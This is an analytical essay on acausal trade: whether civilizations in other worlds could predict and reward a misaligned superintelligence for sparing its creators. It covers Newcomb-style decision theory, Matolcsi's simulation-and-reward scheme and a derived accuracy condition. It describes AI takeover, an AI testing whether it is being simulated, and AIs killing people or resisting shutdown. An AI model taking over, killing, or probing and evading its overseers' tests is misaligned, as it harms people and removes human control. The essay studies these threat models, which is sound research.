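# Whether distant agents can predict a superintelligence's policy well enough to reward it

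## Rewards between agents that never meet

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers meant to give it. If such an AI became a superintelligence, far more capable than any human, and took control of the Earth, it would seem to have no use for its makers and many uses for the planet's matter. Some writers on AI risk hold that it would still have a selfish reason to spare them, that is, to leave them alive and free at some sacrifice to its own goals. In the simplest version of the argument, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible gives up one planet by leaving the Earth to humans. Elsewhere, a civilization that the AI can neither reach nor observe rewards AIs that spare their makers by turning ten planets into paperclips, and does nothing for AIs that don't. If the AI values paperclips wherever they exist, sparing its makers gains it a net nine planets' worth.

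Such a bargain is called acausal trade, an exchange between agents who cannot affect or observe each other, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other does. The civilization offering the reward might descend from a species much like ours that built an AI whose goals it found acceptable. It would give up ten planets in return for something it values, the survival of people in worlds less lucky than its own. Even if such civilizations exist and are willing to trade, the bargain fails if they cannot tell which AIs spare their creators, or if the AI cannot tell that anyone will reward it.

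Acausal reputation is what agents in other worlds believe about an AI's conduct from modelling it. An ordinary reputation rests on a record, as when customers come to a shop because earlier customers got honest change there. An agent in another world will never have a record of the AI, but it may have a model. Someone who has a program's source code can work out what the program will print for an input that nobody has ever entered. A civilization that knew enough might similarly work out what a certain sort of AI does on the day it takes over. The AI cannot improve this reputation by putting on good behaviour, because these agents cannot observe it, and it gains nothing from secrecy, because a good model also covers what it does in private. But if the model is too crude to distinguish AIs that kill from AIs that spare, the AIs that kill get the reward as well as the planet.

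### Newcomb's problem and the decision theories

Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb, is a standard philosophical puzzle about how to act when someone has already predicted your choice. A person faces a small box with $1,000 in it and a large box that holds either $1 million or nothing, and may take both boxes or only the large one. A predictor with a good record has already put the million in the large box if it expected the person to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected the person to take both. The AI faces a similar choice, in which the Earth corresponds to the small box, the distant planets to the million, and the distant agent offering the reward to the predictor.

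Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should consider only what its act causes. Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe it as choosing the act with the best spread of outcomes while holding fixed whatever the agent can't control. The agent can't control what is in the large box. Whether that box is full or empty, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking only the large one, so an agent that follows CDT takes both and usually leaves with $1,000. An AI that follows CDT and is sure it lives in the original world reasons the same way about the Earth, since using the planet causes more paperclips and sparing it causes none anywhere else. An AI that follows CDT has a reason to spare the Earth only if its own act might cause the reward, which could happen if it is a copy that somebody is testing.

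Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should judge an act by how likely each outcome is given that act. This includes counting the act as evidence of what similar agents do. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking only the large box and $11,000 for taking both, so agents who follow EDT take one box. An AI that follows EDT can treat its decision to spare as evidence that distant agents have predicted sparing and are rewarding it, even though the decision has no effect on them.

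Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. In updateless decision theory (UDT), an older related theory, the agent follows the plan that looked best before it made its observations. Followers of both theories take one box. The theories differ from EDT when the large box is transparent and the person can see the million inside. A follower of EDT then takes both boxes, since the choice gives no further evidence about the contents, while a follower of FDT still takes one, because people who would take both rarely find the large box full. The transparent version matters here because an AI may learn that it is in the original world and that no one is testing it. An updateless AI would still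 keep its bargain, but the others might not unless they had bound themselves beforehand.

FDT is contested. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz explained why he had found Yudkowsky and Soares's paper unconvincing when he refereed it for a philosophy journal. He objects that FDT tells a person who could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 to refuse, because people known to refuse seldom receive such demands. Schwarz thinks this is insane, since the demand has already arrived. His more fundamental objection is that FDT requires the agent to suppose that a mathematical function returns something other than its actual output, and the paper gives no method for working out what else would be true under that impossible supposition. Acausal trade faces the same problem, because an AI that follows FDT has to ask how agents in other worlds who might reward it would act if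 its decision procedure had a different output, and nobody has supplied a general way to compute the answer.

None of these theories makes an agent generous to a predictor whose action doesn't depend on the agent's choice. Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which one box holds $1 million and the other holds $1,000, whatever the agent is going to do. His ideal agent takes both. Similarly, giving planets to every AI, whether kind or murderous, gives none of them a reason to be kind. In the ordinary version of the problem, the predictor's action has to depend at least a little on the agent's choice, but the predictor need not be very accurate. With the usual prizes, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff once the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

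### Policies, simulations and measure

The rewarding agent has to predict the AI's policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation it might face. The part that matters most here is whether the AI spares its creators after it has taken over and nobody can stop it. Good behaviour in other situations is weak evidence about this one, because an AI that cooperates while humans can still switch it off may have a policy of killing them once they cannot.

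An agent offering a reward could learn an AI's policy by simulating the AI and its surroundings, or it could predict the policy by reasoning, as a mathematician can prove that a program halts without running it. The method affects which AIs the agent can influence. A simulated AI that spares its creators can directly cause its own reward, so even an AI that follows CDT has a reason to behave well if it cannot rule out that it is in a simulation. Reasoning creates no simulated AI that could cause its own reward, so it can influence only AIs that follow something like EDT, FDT or UDT. However, a simulation has to be good enough to fool the AI. Soares expects a superintelligence to recognise the real world, for instance by how much computing power it contains, or by how a real stock market reacts to superhuman trades.

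Comparing gains and losses across worlds requires giving each world a weight, called its measure, because there may be infinitely many worlds and physics may not treat them all alike. On the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, due to the physicist Hugh Everett, the world keeps splitting into branches, and the theory gives some branches far more weight than others. Soares imagines that humanity is 75 even-odds quantum coincidences away from solving alignment (the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend). The branches where it succeeds would then have a share of about one in 38 billion trillion. Even if the survivors in those branches turned all their matter into paperclips, that would hardly be enough to trade for a single star for humanity in the branches where it failed. The measure of the agents offering a reward is separate from how well they predict, but it scales everything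 they offer.

### From Nelson's promise to Matolcsi's simulations

The philosopher Adam Elga discussed a human version of the problem in 2004. In his example, Dr. Evil learns that opponents have made a duplicate of him, in surroundings just like his own, and will torture the duplicate if it does not surrender. Dr. Evil cannot tell which of the two he is. Elga concluded, though not entirely comfortably, that a rational Dr. Evil should let the threat deter him.

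Three years later Rolf Nelson proposed a similar plan for AI on SL4, a mailing list about advanced technology. He imagined a rogue AI that is about to turn the Earth into computer hardware so it can calculate some quantity to 400 decimal places. Nelson would publicly promise that if a friendly AI arose instead, he would ask it to build a copy of the rogue AI with the same beliefs and observations. The copy would lose power if it tried to destroy humanity, but could finish the calculation if it reformed. The rogue AI, having read the promise on the internet, could not know whether it was the original or the copy. In a stronger version, the friendly AI would work out which promise would have been most effective in 2007, and Nelson would act as if he had made it.

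In a post on his blog, *Things that could go wrong* (2007), Nelson listed ways the plan could fail. The AI might destroy the world before considering that it could be in a simulation. Its builders might program in an axiom that their world is real. An AI with something like EDT might respond by making many simulated copies of itself, and another might have an explicit goal of never giving in to manipulation. Nelson thought the odds of success were small but not negligible, and that an attempt might be worth making given the stakes.

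The philosopher Nick Bostrom briefly took up the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called it "anthropic capture". An AI that believes it may be in a simulation could restrain itself in the hope of pleasing whoever runs it. Nelson's plan also reappears in *Message to Any Future AI*, an essay written to persuade such an AI that its makers are testing its benevolence.

Soares wrote his 2022 post to stop people from taking comfort in these ideas. He argued that a paperclip maximizer cooperates when doing so yields more paperclips, and that wishful thinking tends to overlook that someone has to give up resources. He criticized a plan in which humans ask the AI for half the reachable universe and promise to use that half to run copies of it, rewarding those that behave with 1% of the universe. The AI would score 0.51 by accepting and 1 by keeping everything. He also asked why anyone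 running a simulation should reward an AI for kindness to humans in particular, rather than for making corkscrews.

In the comments, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that much of the post dealt with claims about half the universe, when the claim worth refuting was that an AI might spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on the humans alive today. Another commenter asked about neighbouring branches in which humanity solves alignment. Soares replied that, besides the problem of measure, the survivors would struggle to guess which of many possible AIs had killed their counterparts, and would probably prefer to spend their resources on themselves. He allowed that they might set aside some stars for a mixture of goals that AIs could plausibly have, but thought the prospect looked "pretty dicey".

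In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) based his reply on those successful worlds. In his scheme, the reward comes from resources that the misaligned AI never controlled, which avoids the arithmetic of 1 against 0.51.

1. A civilization that has solved alignment and settled a large part of the universe runs many simulations of societies on the verge of building advanced AI. They are convincing enough to fool a young AI, one just capable of taking over its world. If computers cannot manage this, the civilization uses real planets and watches them in secret.
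2. It waits for a misaligned AI to take over inside a simulation.
3. The AI earns approval if it prevents the building of other dangerous AIs and otherwise leaves the humans unharmed. It must also rewrite its own code so that it is bound never to harm them and to let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation.
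4. If the AI complies, the simulators check that the commitment will hold for its successors too. They then reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe.
5. If the AI harms the humans, or starts testing for a simulation before it has bound itself, the simulators stop it. The best it can then hope for is a server to run on.

An AI in the original world has the same evidence as the simulated ones, and if the civilization runs enough simulations, most AIs with that evidence are simulated. So by committing to the bargain, the AI gives up one planet in the less likely case that it is in the original world and gains ten in the more likely case that it is simulated. It may later conquer the rest of the universe and become sure that nobody is simulating it, but it will already be committed. The scheme can therefore handle AIs that would otherwise go back on the bargain once they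 learned they were not simulated.

Matolcsi would deduct from the ten planets in proportion to the number of people the AI kills while taking over, but would still give it two if it permanently left some human population alive and free. He denies that the proposal involves a trick, although his title suggests one. Humans in the lucky worlds give up planets so that humans in the unlucky ones survive, and he regards this as basically acausal trade under another description.

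Some readers thought the simulations were a distraction. One commenter argued that a paperclip maximizer would consider only its chance of winning and how many extra paperclips the humans would give it, so the number of copies should not matter. Matolcsi agreed that this holds for an ideal maximizer of expected value, but the first AI to take over may not be one, and a naive AI is more likely to respond to a high chance of being in a simulation than to a small chance of a huge reward. He also thought it about 50% likely that anyone offering a reward would have to run simulations anyway, to learn what the AIs want and which of them leave humans alive. This second reason for running simulations seems stronger, since it applies however sophisticated the AI's decision theory is.

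The debate has continued, unresolved, in posts that link to Matolcsi's, including *If one surviving civilization can rescue others, shouldn't civilizations randomize?* (May 2025) and *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (February 2026). Another post, *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, suggests that agents offering rewards could buy much of the information they need. Anyone who simulates a world like ours, whether for entertainment or social science, gains information about who holds power after advanced AI arrives, what they value and whether they trade, and could sell it to neighbours who want to make such bargains. One sceptic objected that nobody has a decision theory that implies acausal trade and is free of serious flaws, so it is premature to be confident that such trade happens at all. A defender answered that simulation-based trade works even under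 CDT, and that EDT and UDT both seem to favour acausal trade, so a few powerful agents with any of these views would be enough. The sceptic seems right to be cautious given how little anyone knows, but the objection doesn't come close to showing that no such trade takes place.

### The predictions the bargain needs

To reward the right AIs, a civilization has to know which AIs arise in worlds it will never see. Matolcsi thinks it could draw a fair sample by simulating how they come about, though Soares's remark about the survivors' guesswork gives reason to doubt this. The civilization also has to know what those AIs want, because ten planets of paperclips are worth nothing to an AI that wants giant gold obelisks. And it has to predict whether they spare their creators, accurately enough that its rewards depend on what they actually do.

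The AI must also make a prediction early, with no experience of the distant agents that might reward it. It needs to judge how likely a reward is, what conduct would earn it, and whether it would be worth more than what the AI would give up. Matolcsi considers this an ordinary problem for a system whose training consisted largely of guessing which actions humans would approve. Unlike the distant agents, though, those humans were present to give their approval.

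## How accurate a prediction has to be

The more a distant agent offers relative to what it asks for, the less accurate its predictions need to be. If it offers a thousand planets in return for one, it can be wrong much more often than if it offers two and still make the deal worthwhile to the AI. The calculation is simplest for an AI that values resources linearly, meaning ten planets are worth ten times as much to it as one. The AI must also take into account the link between its own policy and what distant agents predict, as a follower of EDT or FDT would.

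Suppose that sparing its creators costs this AI an amount c. In other worlds there are payers, agents that would spend an amount r on the AI's goals if they predict that it spares. Let m be the measure of the paying worlds relative to worlds like the AI's own, so that m is 1 when both have the same weight and 0.01 when the paying worlds have a hundredth of it. Let h be the chance that a payer rewards the AI if its policy is to spare, and f the chance that a payer rewards it anyway if its policy is not to spare. An AI that spares can expect m × r × h − c, and an AI that doesn't can expect m × r × f. Sparing is the better policy when

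m × r × (h − f) > c

The difference h − f is the prediction gap. Nobody seems to have published this condition as a theorem, and it is best read as a reconstruction of the arithmetic behind the debate. Soares comes close to stating it in the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He writes that if humanity survives in 1/X of reality and offers the AI 1/Y of its universe, the offer is worth something as long as 1/(X × Y) exceeds the share of resources needed to preserve the humans. This is the same condition with a gap of 1, meaning that the agents offering the reward always predict the AI's policy correctly.

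Under EDT, h and f are ordinary conditional probabilities, but under FDT they are the chances that the agent would be rewarded if its decision procedure returned one answer or the other. Schwarz complains that nobody has explained how to evaluate such suppositions, and his complaint applies to both numbers.

### The gap and the hit rate

A payer's hit rate, the share of its predictions that turn out right, is a poor measure of whether it gives AIs a reason to spare anyone. Suppose that 99 in 100 AIs kill their creators. A payer that always predicts killing is right 99% of the time and never rewards anyone. If 99 in 100 AIs spared their creators instead, a payer that always predicted sparing would also be right 99% of the time, and it would reward every AI. In both cases h equals f, so no AI gains anything by sparing.

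A distant agent that predicts much less accurately can have more influence. Suppose it rewards 30% of the AIs that spare and 10% of those that kill. It fails to reward most of the AIs it wants to reward, and if half of all AIs spare, it is right only 60% of the time. But the gap between the two rates is 0.2, so if it offers ten planets for each one the AI gives up, at equal measure, an AI can expect a net gain of one planet by sparing.

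Suppose a distant agent is right with probability p about AIs that spare and equally often about AIs that kill. The gap between its chance of predicting "spare" for the first kind and for the second is then 2p − 1. As a check, in Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the gap has to exceed 0.001, so p has to exceed 50.05%, as before.

The AI's incentive depends only on the reward multiplied by the gap between h and f, so a distant agent can make up for poor predictions by offering more. But the reward needed rises quickly as the gap shrinks. At equal measure, a distant agent that predicts perfectly needs to give just over one planet for each planet that an AI gives up. If h is 0.51 and f is 0.50, the reward has to exceed 100 planets, and the distant agent gives an average of about 51 planets to each AI that spares and 50 to each AI that kills.

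### Planets and fractions of a universe

At equal measure, Matolcsi's offer of ten planets for one needs a gap above 0.1, which means an accuracy above 55% if the predictor is equally good at predicting acceptance and refusal. One commenter argued that an AI unsure whether people would keep such a promise might put the chance at one half and still accept. That would halve the expected reward, so the gap would have to exceed 0.2.

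Matolcsi says the number ten is made up. If civilizations that solve alignment turn out to be rare, he would compensate with more simulations or larger payments. Only the total payment matters to a linear AI that takes into account its link with distant predictions, so r must represent that total.

Greenblatt, arguing with Soares in the same comments, supposed that keeping humans alive and happy would use less than one 100-millionth of the AI's universe, and that the AI would gain a millionth of another universe of equal measure in return. He made the reward generous to avoid an argument about whether it was enough. If keeping humans alive and happy used the full 100-millionth, the gap would have to exceed 0.01, so a distant agent that predicted correctly more than 50.5% of the time would be accurate enough.

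He then tried a more cautious assumption, that evolved life controls about 1% of the measure and spends a millionth of its resources on saving others from AIs. If the worlds offering the reward have 1% as much measure as worlds like the AI's own, a perfect predictor's offer is worth one 100-millionth of a universe, exactly what the AI would give up by sparing humans. The gap would have to be more than 1, which is impossible. Greenblatt thought that one 100-millionth would still buy a lot, and he would be right if sparing humans took far fewer resources than his upper limit. If it took a tenth of that limit, a gap above 0.1 would be enough.

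High accuracy is therefore decisive only for a fairly narrow range of offers. If an offer is generous, predictions slightly better than chance are enough, and if it is too small, even perfect predictions don't help. But predictions can be arbitrarily close to chance. If the gap between distant agents' predictions for AIs that spare and AIs that kill is only a billionth, none of these offers is nearly large enough.

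### What sparing costs

Estimates of c vary enormously. One of the smaller ones comes from Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, which imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with a shell to catch all its light. If the AI left a hole for the sunlight that reaches the Earth, it would lose about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of its income. Yudkowsky argues that even a tiny loss can be a reason to refuse, just as Bernard Arnault, with a fortune of $170 billion, would refuse a request for $77.18. A tiny c makes the gap required by the condition above tiny too, but the AI still needs something in return. An AI that went on to settle other galaxies would lose a far smaller share of its total income.

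A commenter on Matolcsi's post pointed out that leaving Earth its sunlight also wouldn't take energy from the AI at first, because it won't enclose the Sun for some time. Keeping people alive while it builds its first factories may set it back much more. The fastest way to start settling space might be to turn the whole Earth into an industrial base for launching probes, which would leave it uninhabitable.

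Matolcsi bases his estimate of the loss from delay on a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that each year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach as the universe expands. Ten planets would not come close to making up for three galaxies, but three galaxies are only about 1 in 5 billion of everything reachable. Expanding alien civilizations could increase the loss by taking territory that the AI would otherwise have reached. Matolcsi thinks the nearest are probably at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise they would already have conquered the Earth, and concludes that a year's delay loses at most 1 in 100 million of what the AI could reach. That limit is rough, because the volume of a region shrinks about three times as fast, proportionally, as its radius. The loss could be nearer 3 in 100 million if such civilizations surround us.

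He would respond by raising the payment to perhaps one part in ten million of the universe, and thinks enough people care about their friends and families to fund it. The thresholds then look like this:

| Case | Cost | Reward | Relative measure of paying worlds | Gap must exceed | Accuracy must exceed, if equal in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000 | $1 million | 1 | 0.001 | 50.05% |
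| Ten planets for one | 1 planet | 10 planets | 1 | 0.1 | 55% |
| Greenblatt's figures | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million | 1 | 0.01 | 50.5% |
| Greenblatt's figures, fewer payers | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million | 0.01 | 1 | impossible |
| A year's delay, no aliens | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 | 0.002 | 50.1% |
| A year's delay, with aliens | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 | 0.1 | 55% |

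The delay might be shorter, or it might cause no additional loss. Matolcsi suggests that a sensible AI would want to spend time making sure its successors shared its goals before launching probes it might lose control of. It could also build its factories on Mars.

Another commenter was more worried about what could happen to the AI during an extra year on Earth, when someone could build a rival AI or an asteroid could strike. This risk could easily be the AI's largest expected loss. For a linear AI with a universe to win, an added one-in-a-million chance of losing everything is an expected loss of a millionth of a universe. That cancels out the whole reward in Greenblatt's example, even if the agents offering it predict perfectly.

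For the same reason, payers can do little to restrain an AI during the takeover itself. Matolcsi admits that losing the planets he would deduct for deaths would be negligible to an AI compared with a better chance of being the first to take over. He expects the bargain to prevent pointless killing, but not the use of nuclear weapons if they would help the AI win. The condition is much easier to meet once an AI has won and is deciding what to do with the survivors.

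### Diminishing returns

Some AIs might care a great deal about their first planet and hardly at all about their billionth. For them, c and r have to measure how much they value what they give up and receive, which may have little to do with the number of planets. Matolcsi expects this to make the bargain easier. An AI that only wants to survive, or to finish some enormous but limited task, gains almost nothing from one more planet, but it has a lot to lose if it is in a simulation and the simulators switch it off.

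He would offer such an AI guaranteed survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human goals. If it only spared the humans, it would have a 50% chance of survival, and if it harmed them, at most 25%. Assuming the simulators make no mistakes, sparing the humans would therefore raise a simulated AI's chance of survival by at least 25 percentage points. If an AI thought it had a 40% chance of being in such a simulation, giving up a planet it barely needs would raise its overall chance of survival by at least ten points.

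This works because an AI in a simulation owns nothing outside it, so a small gift can matter a great deal to it. The advantage mostly disappears if the AI is sure it controls a real universe and cares about the total across all worlds. Ten planets elsewhere then matter about as little to it as one planet at home, and the ratio between them is much the same as before.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* finds a similar advantage before an AI has rebelled, when an attempt might fail. If a misaligned AI is sufficiently risk-averse, paying it about ten cents a day could be enough to make it cooperate. An AI that has already taken over no longer faces the risk of a failed rebellion, so the possibility that it is in a simulation has to give it a reason to cooperate instead.

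### Rival bids

Other agents may offer to reward the AI for doing something else with the Earth. In the comments under Matolcsi's post, Soares gives the example of an AI in another branch that promises to turn its last two planets into paperclips if this AI turns its last planet into staples. If that branch has more measure than the worlds where humans survived, its offer may be better than the humans'.

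If sparing the humans means giving up a rival offer worth b, net of the resources the AI would use to earn it, the expected reward for sparing has to exceed c + b. With ten planets on offer at equal measure and a rival offer worth five, the gap has to exceed 0.6 instead of 0.1. Some agents might also reward AIs for killing their creators. They weaken the case for sparing in proportion to their measure, the size of their reward, and how well they can tell which AIs have done it, so a rival with a gap of zero has no influence, however much it promises.

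Matolcsi doubts that many rivals would outbid humans for the Earth. Many people would give up far more than one planet to save it, whereas an AI with linear returns would never give up more than one planet to get one. Some of the bids may also be compatible. Greenblatt points out that if aliens want copies of human minds, the AI can sell them copies and keep its own. A harder case for Matolcsi is an AI that can imagine so many possible simulators, with such different wishes, that it stops trying to please any of them. He thinks this unlikely because a successful human civilization would be an unusually obvious candidate simulator. That seems plausible for an AI that humans built, though it depends on how many other reasons there are to simulate a world like ours.

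### Causal decision theory and weak predictors

An AI that follows CDT and is sure it isn't in a simulation treats h and f as equal, however accurate the distant predictors are. If it might be in a simulation, its choice could affect its reward, because the simulators can watch what it does instead of predicting it. Let s be the probability it assigns to being in a simulation whose owners will reward it for sparing and give it nothing otherwise. By sparing, it gains r with probability s and loses c with probability 1 − s. If it would gain ten planets for sparing one, it should spare when s is more than 1 in 11, or about 9%.

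One of Matolcsi's commenters suggested that the AI's older self could undermine this. After killing everyone and taking over the universe, it could run its own simulations of young AIs to keep its younger self confident that killing was safe. Matolcsi replied that running simulations takes few resources, and that most of the resources would go to rewarding the simulated AIs more than humans do. Another commenter warned that an AI of this kind could lose all its resources to whoever simulated it with the most tempting rewards.

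A person can also exploit a follower of CDT without simulations, using predictions only slightly better than chance. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. The box the buyer chooses has a 25% chance of containing $3, so it is worth 75 cents on average, and the buyer loses an average of 25 cents.

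A follower of CDT buys one anyway. It reasons that the money is already in place and that its choice can't change which boxes are full. The seller predicted at most one purchase, so at least one box contains money. Whatever the buyer believes about the prediction, it must therefore give one of the boxes at least a 50% chance of being full. That box seems worth at least $1.50, a profit of 50 cents. As soon as the buyer has paid, it realises that its choice was evidence that the box is empty, and regrets the purchase.

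Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the seller can profit with any accuracy above 50%, not just 75%, if she adjusts the prize. She could get 50% by tossing a coin, since the buyer always takes one of the two boxes. A seller who is right 51% of the time could put $2.02 in each box she expects the buyer to leave. The buyer then thinks at least one box is worth $1.01 or more, but the box it takes is actually worth about 99 cents on average. People are often predictable enough for this. By October 2020, one rock-paper-scissors program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against humans and won 61% more often than it lost.

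In a second version, the seller offers on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that it will otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose 25 cents by doing so, so it pays to cancel. It loses 20 cents for certain, although it could have kept all its money by refusing both offers.

Defenders of CDT have several replies. A buyer could choose a box by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict, and make a profit on average, but an ordinary follower of CDT never strictly prefers to toss the coin. The seller could also watch for coin tosses and empty the boxes when she sees one. Alternatively, the buyer could follow on Tuesday whatever plan CDT would have recommended on Monday. This avoids the 20-cent fee, but not the loss when there is only one offer. A buyer who considers several sets of probabilities, and judges each purchase by the worst of them, would refuse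 to buy either box but still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider their example devastating for CDT in its usual form, but leave room for a substantially modified version.

Their result shows that weak predictors can take money from an agent that ignores what its choices reveal, but not that they can persuade such an agent to spare anyone. An AI that follows CDT might well change its decision theory to protect itself from people like the seller. If a predictor hasn't yet examined the AI, CDT recommends that the AI pay to commit to taking only one box in Newcomb's problem, since the commitment will affect what the predictor finds. But nothing the AI does to itself can affect a prediction made in a world it can't reach, so this reasoning doesn't give it a reason to commit to sparing its creators.

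The sale of the boxes also differs from the bargain over the Earth because the buyer does best if the seller has no idea which box it will choose. An AI that hopes to earn ten planets by sparing its creators benefits from being predictable, because distant agents who have no idea what it will do can't reward it for sparing them any more often than for killing them.

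## Predicting which AIs arise and what they want

To reward an AI for sparing its creators, a distant agent has to know what the AI values as well as predict whether it will spare them. No matter, energy or message passes between their worlds, so the agent can't give the AI planets to use as it likes. Instead, the agent has to turn planets in its own world into something the AI values.

### Making paperclips or running a copy

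A distant agent could reward the AI by making the paperclips itself, but it would need a detailed enough description of the AI's goal. "Paperclips" is shorthand in this debate for whatever odd thing an AI ends up wanting when training goes wrong, such as a molecule of a particular shape. Such a goal may be hard to describe, and if the distant agent gets the shape slightly wrong, the AI may not value the result at all.

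Alternatively, distant agents could run a copy of the AI and give the planets to the copy, as Matolcsi proposes in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. The copy would use the planets for its own goals, so the agents wouldn't have to understand those goals. But they would need the AI's program, or some process that produces an AI with the same goals. Soares points out that the humans who have the exact program are mostly the ones who built the AI, and they are dead. Survivors live in branches where nobody built it, so they have to guess how it came about in other branches.

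How closely the copy has to match the original AI depends on the AI's goal. If an AI wants paperclips and doesn't care where they are or who makes them, a distant agent can reward it by giving resources to any other AI that makes paperclips. If it wants to go on existing, the distant agent has to run something that the AI would count as itself. If it wants to do something to the humans or the Earth in its own world, no distant agent can give it that. Matolcsi expects such AIs to be fairly rare.

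A distant agent may also know exactly what an AI wants and be unwilling to provide it. Matolcsi finds it plausible that training on human data will leave AIs with strong preferences about what happens to people or animals, and that satisfying some of these preferences on ten planets would be an atrocity. He would look for a substitute. For example, an AI that loved fox-hunting could have thirty planets instead of ten, provided it hunted robot foxes that feel nothing. An agent running a copy of the AI can ask it whether this would be enough. An agent that makes the goods itself has no copy to ask, so it must also predict the AI's answer.

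### Soares's objection

In the comments on his 2022 post, Soares illustrated his doubt that survivors could guess which AI had killed their counterparts. He imagined that humanity survives in 1% of its branches, another 1% end up as paperclips, another 1% as giant gold obelisks, and so on. The survivors would then have many AIs to trade with besides the paperclip maximizer.

In a comment under Matolcsi's post, Soares argued that a civilization with limited computing power can't calculate which histories, and so which misaligned AIs, are given substantial measure by physics and which are given almost none. It can invent histories that look realistic, with believable people, companies and AIs, but nearly all of them will hardly occur anywhere. Soares compares the real histories to thin, wiggly curves etched all over a disk. It is easy to pick a random point on the disk and draw a plausible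 curve through it, but much harder to pick only points that lie on the etched curves.

Soares compares the problem to working out the past of a gas that someone squeezed into the corner of a box long ago and then let spread out. Given the temperature and pressure today, a physicist can easily write down an arrangement of particles that fits the measurements, but running that arrangement backwards would almost certainly not return the gas to the corner. Starting the calculation ten minutes earlier would hardly help, since the gas had already spread out by then. Soares thinks an agent offering a reward might similarly have to simulate a good part of the quantum multiverse from the Big Bang onwards to find out which civilizations really fell.

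The last step is to calculate how much of a payer's spending this ignorance wastes. Uncertainty, or entropy, is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one fair coin toss. If a payer's guesses have one more bit of uncertainty than the real distribution of AIs, they include twice as many plausible candidates as there are real ones, so only half of its spending goes to real ones. Each further bit halves that share. Ten extra bits leave about a thousandth, and fifty leave less than a quadrillionth.

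### The figures of 75, 50 and 1,000 bits

Soares's figures measure different things, and the discussion sometimes confused them. The 75 bits, described earlier as 75 even-odds quantum coincidences, are a threshold for trade. Survivors whose branches are less likely than that couldn't buy a single star with everything they own. Soares said he hadn't arrived at the number by trying to estimate humanity's chances.

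Soares guessed that once a population has failed badly at alignment, the branches in which the same people succeed have far less measure than one part in 2^75. Matolcsi and Greenblatt replied that this was hard to square with working on AI safety at all. They argued that a little quantum randomness a few decades ago decided whether Soares was born, and that if one person's career can lower the risk by even one part in ten billion, the surviving branches must have far more measure than he guessed. Soares agreed that 75 chance events would very likely be enough for success if they could start fifty years ago, since they could change who was born. He guessed that it would take more than 75 starting from the present, but said he hadn't thought about it in detail.

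All of this concerns m in the accuracy condition, the measure of the worlds that offer the reward. It depends on how long ago the survivors' history split from that of the people they want to save. Survivors whose history split from ours very recently would think of the dead as themselves, but there are hardly any such survivors. More survivors split from us earlier, but they also have more doomed populations to look after. Knowing exactly what every AI wanted would not increase the number of survivors in either case.

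Soares guessed that a distant branch of humanity, even after spending the resources of whole stars on predicting which AIs arise and what they want, would be left with at least 50 bits of uncertainty beyond that in the physics. He also assumed that one in a billion of our cousin branches survives, which adds a loss of about 30 bits, for a total of 80. At 75 bits, the survivors would have to offer their entire universe in exchange for one star, so at 80 bits the same offer would get them a thirty-second of a star. He considered 50 bits a very generous estimate, and thought that even mature superintelligences could easily be left with 1,000 bits of uncertainty.

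Losing 50 bits would be less damaging if survivors were plentiful. If the worlds offering a reward had equal measure, a survivor that gave away its whole universe would still be offering the AI the equivalent of about 34 million stars. The AI would gain from that trade if sparing humanity meant giving up only the Sun. But 34 million stars are less than a quadrillionth of the universe, and on Ord's figure a year's delay would lose the AI far more, about one part in 5 billion. A loss of 1,000 bits would make any offer worthless. Soares described himself as very uncertain about these numbers, and they rest on little more than the comparison with gas.

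### Sampling at random

One commenter objected that if it takes 100 bits to specify which misaligned superintelligence a planet like ours will produce, there are about 10^30 possibilities, too many for anyone to give ten planets to each. Matolcsi answered that a civilization could let a quantum random event choose one AI and reward only that one, while other branches of the same civilization would choose other AIs. If an AI arises in one world out of 2^100, it would also be chosen in one draw out of 2^100, so he concluded that each type would be rewarded about as often as it occurs. This argument relies on simulations providing a fair sample, which he expected they would. He worried a little that he had the argument wrong, "as acausal thinking is hard".

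Soares's list of paperclips and obelisks shows why the reply works if the sample is fair. Suppose that humanity survives in 1% of branches and that the other 99% are split evenly among 99 sorts of AI, each of which would give up one planet to spare its creators. Each surviving civilization picks one sort at random and makes it an offer. The survivors have as much measure as the paperclip maximizers, but only one in 99 of them picks paperclips, so the offer has to exceed 99 planets. If the other 99% of branches all contain paperclip maximizers instead, every survivor offers paperclips, but the offers are spread across 99 times as many paperclip maximizers, so each offer still has to exceed 99 planets. The offer has to be this large because survivors are rare, and the variety of goals doesn't increase it.

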